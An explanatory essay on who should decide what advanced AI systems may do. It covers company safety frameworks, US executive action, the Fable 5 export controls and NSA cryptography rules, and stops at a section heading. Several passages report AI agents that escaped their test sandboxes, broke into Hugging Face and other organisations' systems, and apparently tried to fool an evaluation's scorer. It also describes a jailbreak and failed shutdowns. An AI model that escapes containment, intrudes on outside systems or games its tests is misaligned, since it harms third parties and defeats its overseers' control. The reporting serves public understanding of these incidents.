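# Who should decide whether AI systems may think, and what authority regulators have over machine cognition

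## What it means to permit or forbid machine thinking

The governance of machine thinking concerns who, if anyone, may decide which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems people build and run, and what problems those systems work on. The companies that build the systems still make most of these decisions, though governments have begun to make some of them. People disagree about whether this authority should belong to the executive and its security agencies, an elected legislature, a specialist regulator, an international authority set up by treaty, or no public body at all. They often argue about different things, because "allowing an AI to think" can refer to many different acts. A ban on training large models and a ban on asking an existing model about encryption, for example, apply to different people at different times and require different kinds of enforcement.

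### What counts as thinking

In this debate, "thinking" is best taken to mean processing information to solve problems. A more exact term is "machine cognition", which means the reasoning, planning and problem-solving an AI system does, whether or not it experiences anything.

Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) covers the main arguments over whether behaviour can prove that a machine thinks. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine thinks if it can pass for human in typed conversation, convincing its interrogators at least 30% of the time after five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did so 73% of the time in an experiment that two cognitive scientists reported in March 2025. The philosopher John Searle had objected in 1980 that a person who knows only English could follow a rule book for matching Chinese symbols, and so give good answers in Chinese without understanding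 a word. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. For the purposes of regulation he was nearly right, because a regulator can restrict what a machine does without deciding whether it thinks.

Whether a system reasons or merely imitates reasoning is one part of the old dispute that does matter to regulators. The Brookings commentary proposes testing this with problems unlike those the system trained on, which a system that has learned to reason will solve and a mimic will not. The test needs no theory of experience. Evidence that AI systems can solve such problems has since accumulated. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the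 internet. Those weaknesses matter equally whether or not the models that helped expose them feel anything.

Lawyers can work with the same functional sense of the word. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines superintelligence by performance alone, as AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Kolt also argues that AI agents become subjects of law in practice, without legal personhood, because their actions either comply with the law or break it. Statutes in California and New York already refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Consciousness might give a system a moral claim against being shut down, but nobody has to settle that before asking who may restrict what the system does.

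### Weights, training compute and inference

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, commonly hundreds of billions or more, and training sets their values. A computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares the output with the correct continuation, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights according to how well it did.

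Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training on text is six operations per weight in use for every word fragment in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights in use on twenty trillion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Inference means running the finished model, which is when the model does its thinking for a user or a task. It needs about a third as many operations per fragment as training, and a single answer involves thousands of fragments rather than the trillions used in training. So whoever holds the weights can run the model on a tiny fraction of the hardware that produced it. This matters for enforcement because a large training run occupies a data centre for weeks or months and is hard to hide, whereas the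 resulting weights are a file that someone can copy.

### One model from idea to daily use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Deciding what to permit requires finer categories, because a permit applies to something different at nearly every step of a model's development and use.

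When a researcher at an AI company thinks of a new training method, or of a new class of problem to set a model, there is nothing yet to switch off, so a permit can apply only to the method, the topic or the people who work on it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, is weighing rules of this sort for AI-powered cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say the proposals include government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on codes, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. The United States has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. An employer can quickly move a researcher to other work, but a government must first learn that the research exists, and it mostly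 cannot enforce its rules abroad. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian therefore expects the effort to fail, because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Washington's attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs failed.

A training run gives regulators something physical to regulate. A rule can require permission for runs above a certain amount of computing power, and the developer, the owner of the data centre, or a government that gives orders to either can enforce it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its power as a developer in August 2026 to pause frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

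Testing makes it possible to regulate a capability directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and chose what would follow. A state that wanted to base legal requirements on capability would need testers it trusted, with access to the model before release.

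A rule that bases permission on test results has to allow some of the thinking during the tests, which can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discloses that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their capabilities.

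A company can next put the model to work among its own staff. A permit would then cover particular uses and how the weights are kept, since a thief who copied them could ignore every rule that binds the company. Outsiders see least at this stage. The company can log and cut off any session, while a government depends on the company's reports, inspectors or employees who talk. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' code-breaking work, and that the laboratories handle their own security.

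A regulator's control over a released model depends heavily on whether the company publishes the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can later withdraw the model from some or all users, so an order to the company takes effect quickly. Once the weights are published, copies spread and no order can recall them, so requiring permission does little unless the company must get it before publishing.

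From then on, the thinking happens at inference, and a rule can apply to a use, a kind of user or a subject. OpenAI distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. Such a rule could bind either kind of business. A rule is much harder to enforce against someone running downloaded weights on a private machine. Sellers can also enforce their own restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which in effect bars a topic.

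*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the Knight Institute's series on data and democracy, argues for focusing on this last stretch. It holds that regulation should target the "AI system", meaning a computational tool together with the institution that uses it, and that the tool's technical details matter less. That is persuasive for an algorithm that predicts pupils' exam scores, where the harm depends on what schools and examiners do with the prediction. It fits the encryption findings poorly, because they came from tests on unreleased models, and a regulator who watched only schools, hospitals and banks would have missed them.

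### Power, legal authority, legitimacy and knowledge

"Who decides?" can be a question about power, legal authority, legitimacy or knowledge. Power is the practical ability to stop a system or let it run. Legal authority is a power that a constitution, statute or treaty gives to a named body. Legitimacy is the moral right to decide for others, which a body may lack even when it has legal authority. Knowledge is the understanding of a system that a good decision requires. People easily confuse these. If a company understands its model better than anyone else, that is a reason to listen to the company, but it doesn't settle whether the company should make the final decision. A government may be able to shut down a data centre without having the legal authority to do so.

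In the cryptography affair of late 2026, knowledge, power and legal authority did not clearly belong to the same party. The companies had the knowledge first. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, so legislators and most outside cryptographers cannot judge how serious the danger is. The companies also had the power to stop, and Geo News's sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research when the NSA asked. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, found it unclear whether all of them had, and the companies' joint statement mentions no pause. The legal authority behind the request is unclear. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Historically, the Commerce Department was responsible for guarding against the spread of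 American cryptography.

As for legitimacy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government was right to claim decisions about how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results. That is only one regulated company's consent, and the people who rely on encryption could hardly consent to an arrangement they had not heard of. According to one of the sources, the government may also classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. VandeHei reports that the NSA also scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but judges the handling of the encryption problem smart. A decision may be wise even if the body that made it had a doubtful right to make it in private.

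### Two default rules

An authority needs time to decide whether to allow an AI system, so a default rule must apply in the meantime. The system can be allowed unless the authority forbids it, or forbidden unless the authority allows it, as with licensing. The choice of default determines who bears the burden of delay and uncertainty. While a regulator cannot tell whether a system is dangerous, the first rule lets it run anyway, and the second keeps it from running and doing whatever good it might have done.

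AI companies have endorsed versions of both defaults. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. This fits most naturally with the first default, since release goes ahead until someone steps in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) leaned towards the second default, but for training rather than deployment. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use.

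OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. If no developer can meet the standard of proof, "forbidden unless allowed" becomes a ban. A country could also set different defaults for different activities. It could leave research unrestricted, license large training runs, and let companies offer a licensed model for any use until a regulator objects.

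### From an open letter to government action

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Companies had no duty to comply, and no general pause followed. By 2026 officials and legislators were using or seeking powers of their own. In June the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, then lifted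 the controls by the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. By October Anthropic had received the NSA's request to halt cryptography research.

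## The case for leaving the decision to developers and users

Most machine cognition still happens without any government's permission, and some people want to keep it that way. One of their arguments is that people now think with AI tools, so nobody should need permission to use them, and the state should act only when somebody does harm. The other is that the companies developing AI know their own systems best, so they should decide what to train, release or halt, under safety rules they write themselves. The two arguments are often made together, but they partly conflict, because the second makes the company a gatekeeper and the first leaves no room for one.

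### Thinking with a machine

From the New World's *Thou Shalt Not Censor Thought*, an essay against the Biden administration's AI policy, argues that people use language models for private reflection and research as much as for writing to one another. Laws on threats, fraud and impersonation have traditionally applied to what one person communicates to another, and nobody cares about a threat uttered in an empty room. On this view, a person using a model alone is like someone speaking in an empty room, and the state may act only on what they later send to other people.

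The essay criticises a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, which favoured holding everyone from developer to user accountable for AI. The essay objects that duties placed on developers end up affecting users' private thinking. That is a good point, since a rule that never mentions users can still change what a model will help them work out. The essay also predicts that the policy would enforce ideological conformity, but the passages it quotes are about accountability and don't mention political content.

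The empty room comparison works well for a chatbot that only answers questions but poorly for an agent that can run code and use the internet, because such an agent can affect strangers without its user sending anyone a message. The law can also restrict what a person does alone in an empty room. Most countries, for example, prohibit building a bomb there.

In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) uses risk rather than privacy to decide where regulation is justified. Inserra accepts extreme caution for autonomous weapons but would treat most uses of AI as "innocent until proven guilty". Under this approach, which advocates call permissionless innovation, people may build and try new technology without approval, while the government enforces existing law and otherwise relies on flexible "soft law". Inserra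 argues that regulation reduces the variety of models available because large companies can afford to comply and new ones often can't. Competition can also correct a bad developer, since a dissatisfied chatbot user can sign up with a rival in minutes, without leaving contacts behind as they would on a social network.

Switching models is a reasonable remedy for slanted politics, but it doesn't help a person harmed by somebody else's model. Inserra also accepts that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons. So even this position includes limits on what a machine may work out for its user, set by the company. If every leading company imposes the same limits, users can avoid them only by running a model with published weights.

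After the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, writers in this tradition asked for predictable rules more than for no rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that all AI models, like all software, have vulnerabilities, and asked whether the government now had a kill switch to use each time one surfaced. It wanted frameworks durable enough for others to build on. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato, Frazier (2026) urged Congress to legislate. Frazier argues that the rule of law requires that people know the rules, can adjust to them in advance, and face only decision-makers with clear authority. In Frazier's view, purely private governance, such as a company's internal policy, can fail that standard, as can improvised executive action.

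### Montana's right to compute

Montana has put a version of the users' argument into law. The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when a government action restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources privately for lawful purposes, and thereby infringes their fundamental rights to property and free expression. Such actions "must be limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to fulfil a compelling government interest. Under the Act's definition of that interest, an agency defending a rule would have to show that the rule serves an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, and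 that less restrictive means could not achieve it. US courts apply a similar test to some restrictions on speech.

The Act defines computational resources broadly to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, and the government actions it covers include permit requirements. If Montana tried to license large training runs, or to forbid people from asking a model about encryption, a challenger could invoke the test. The Act's examples of compelling interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, but not dangerous capabilities in a model. The list is open-ended, however, and the preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing poses a high risk to public health and safety.

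The Act binds only state and local government, so it would not restrict the Commerce Department or the NSA. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it or write exceptions. The phrase "lawful purposes" is also unclear. If the state made a certain kind of training a crime, a court would have to decide whether the Act still protected it. The James Madison Institute says the guarantee covers organisations as well as individuals, but the operative sentence refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", so an AI company might have to argue that it is covered.

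An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The enacted text requires only that whoever uses such a system write a reasonable risk management policy, which they can do after the system is running.

### How a company's safety framework works

The argument for letting developers decide is that they know more about their models and can act faster than regulators. A company can test a model months before outsiders see it, and can stop a training run without waiting for a law. The argument's weakness is that the company also profits from going ahead. A safety framework is meant to deal with this by committing the company in advance.

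The company first names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and describes the threshold at which it would become a serious danger. The company then tests its models against that threshold. A model that crosses it needs specified safeguards, which might include tighter security for the weights, filters on what users can ask, and closer monitoring. If the company can't provide them, it must hold back the release or, at a high enough level of danger, halt development.

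Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is a private form of licensing in which the company licenses itself. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

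Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a similar document. The current version lists the company's planned safeguards for each threshold beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and attributes the difference to the limits of what a single developer can do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company will publish risk reports every three to six months but promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review. Tech Trenches is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that the 2023 policy contained one truly binding commitment, to pause if Anthropic's models became too capable for it to keep safe, and that this commitment has been dropped.

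OpenAI has been rewriting its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. That is a sensible reason to revise it. But a company that can rewrite its own rules can also weaken them when they become expensive, without giving users or bystanders a vote.

These rules also restrict users directly. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI reserves some of its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities for experts who pass its vetting. If a biologist fails, the company is the authority that refuses permission. Anyone who believes that people have a right to think with these tools should find that troubling, even if a private company has the right to choose its customers.

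### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 severely tested the claim that developers know their systems best. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed around the end of May that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the evaluation could continue.

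Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own systems, and on 20 July, twelve days after the main attack began, it found evidence that its agents were responsible. It announced this publicly the following day.

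The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. No human had told them to attack anyone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

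This is awkward for the view that the state should wait for harmful conduct and then punish it. The main US hacking statute is written for people who break into computers intentionally, so it is a poor fit for a test that got out of hand. Civil liability might fit better. The authorities did respond under existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A defender of permissionless innovation can fairly say the system worked as intended, but the remedy came weeks after the harm. That delay may be tolerable when the loss is copied code, but it would be much less tolerable if the next target were a hospital.

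OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and said it had since improved its monitoring. It also invited METR and Redwood to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which METR called an excellent precedent.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were more critical of the arrangement. Three outside researchers had six days. They could not examine the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and OpenAI limited them to a period ending on 13 July. They had so much material that they relied on another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the activity, to analyse much of it. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been good reasons for these limits, but they object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and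 what they saw".

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's response is also the best evidence that developers can restrain themselves. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It cited the July incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

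OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said these measures brought great cost and delay to its research. It also adopted a rule that if monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The rule failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

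OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned further training of the model involved and planned a new run. It resumed training frontier models without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. But in October, METR and Redwood reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

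The company has since described a central halt system in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the halt system itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞 explains that the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. That should help with failures like the one in September. It would not have helped in June, when staff saw the alert and chose to let the evaluation run, because the 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to intervene.

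No other leading company matched the August pause. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one. Yet in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Anthropic may still have needed a pause less than OpenAI did, but outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account to judge that.

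### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI research. The disclosure was in an amendment to its registration statement, which a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on expected progress and the overall acceleration of its work, not on what its current models had shown. FutureSearch does not treat the disclosure as a formal finding that a particular model had crossed the threshold.

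Acting on a forecast is reasonable here. If AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, a company that waits for proof may have little time to add safeguards. The disclosure is also more credible than a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement.

But Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome it was warning about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the original October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and its expectation as losing to rivals without it. On this reading, investors are paying for the same capability that prompts Anthropic's warning. Honest managers can handle such a conflict, and declaring the threshold early is some evidence of honesty, but the framework lets those same managers decide what the warning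 requires.

### Bystanders, staff and competitors

Neither argument gives much of a role to anyone other than the developer and the user. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, KSL reports. In one case, according to TechSpot, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The Australian authorities had no part in deciding whether the agent should run, and they could not respond to the intrusion until they learned of it. OpenAI's disclosure policy now lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident. If staff disagree, its Safety Advisory Group decides, so the company still controls what the public learns.

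Some people with inside knowledge of AI companies have not trusted their employers to act responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

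The two resignations complicate the claim that decisions should go to those who know the systems best, because a company's knowledge is spread among people who disagree, and its leaders choose whose judgement to follow. Two resignations can't show what most employees think, though.

Even leaders who want to slow down have reason not to do it alone. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause in June only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. A company that stops by itself loses money and perhaps its lead, while the danger from its competitors remains, so it can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still continue at full speed.

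An agreement would solve that problem, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Under US law, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies actually agreed, because similar public statements by competitors are not enough.

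Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Either an exemption or guidance would reduce the companies' legal risk in coordinating. It would also give the government a say in which kinds of slowing they may agree on, so the decision would no longer belong to developers alone.

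## The case for the executive and its security agencies

The executive is the only public body that can act almost as fast as an AI company. Passing a bill takes months, but Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026.

The case for executive control also rests on secret intelligence. An agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn that a hostile group is trying to steal a model's weights when neither the company nor legislators know, and the agency often can't explain this publicly without exposing its source. The president is also responsible for defence. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid, voters will blame the president no matter who built the model, so it would be odd to leave the president with no means of preventing such an attack.

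The government also has some of the relevant expertise. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test the best models for dangerous abilities and handle a sudden encryption crisis. When a model finds a flaw in an encryption method, the NSA may be the only body able to judge whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about it. This argument is strong for encryption and hacking but much weaker for dangers outside the agency's expertise, such as a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

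### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models.

The system starts with a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, it should cover a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would exclude. However, because the tests are secret, developers will find it hard to work out in advance whether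 their models qualify.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

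All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reads the clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also points out that a workable mandatory system would need the government benchmark.

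The order gives the government 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that this is commonly misreported as 30 days before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a model could stay within a small circle indefinitely if its developer agreed.

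### Why critics call it licensing

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but critics think this means little when the same government has other ways to hurt the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites two events from its first month: the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release the models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. Section 3 gave nobody the power to require that, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight, and a request is hard to refuse after that.

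The administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question directly affects allies, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards on one of the Anthropic models before its launch. VandeHei reports that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them.

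If the government can in practice reject a model, "licensing" is a fair word for the arrangement. It is worse than formal licensing in one respect, because an applicant who is refused a licence can usually demand reasons and appeal, while a company that has "voluntarily" held back its model has no refusal to challenge in court.

Large companies may still prefer executive oversight. Just Security argues that leading developers can gain more from access to officials than from general rules, because government approval marks them as responsible and smaller competitors struggle to get the same treatment. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status. The advice was sensible because the order set no criteria, but it also shows why critics expect patronage.

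### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking). Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

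Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report on the letter, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

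The letter also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports Sacks's claim that officials had told Anthropic of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and called the export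 order a reluctant last resort. Amazon reportedly discovered the jailbreak, and it was unlikely to be hostile to Anthropic because it invests in the company and supplies some of its computing power.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described something much smaller. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had once gone further and written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model it tested could do the same, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

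Both sides accept that the safeguards had a gap, but they disagree about whether it was dangerous. The best public evidence is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If it is accurate, the government removed a model for doing something that models still on sale could do equally well. The comparison comes from an interested party, but the government's own testers give it some support. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

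The government may have had information it did not share. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that a Chinese group had accessed the model. That would explain an order about foreigners better than the jailbreak does, because a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would still have let American criminals use Fable.

The controls ended in two stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to customers the next day. Anthropic and Axios' *Trump administration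 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) give the same dates. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a far vaguer standard than closing a security gap.

Anthropic had to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests, reducing what ordinary users can get Fable to work on. The company also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents some of this as an extension of earlier cooperation, but Executive Order 14409 could only invite companies to do much of it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026),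 Lutnick's letter of 26 June also recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details.

### Whether using a model is an export

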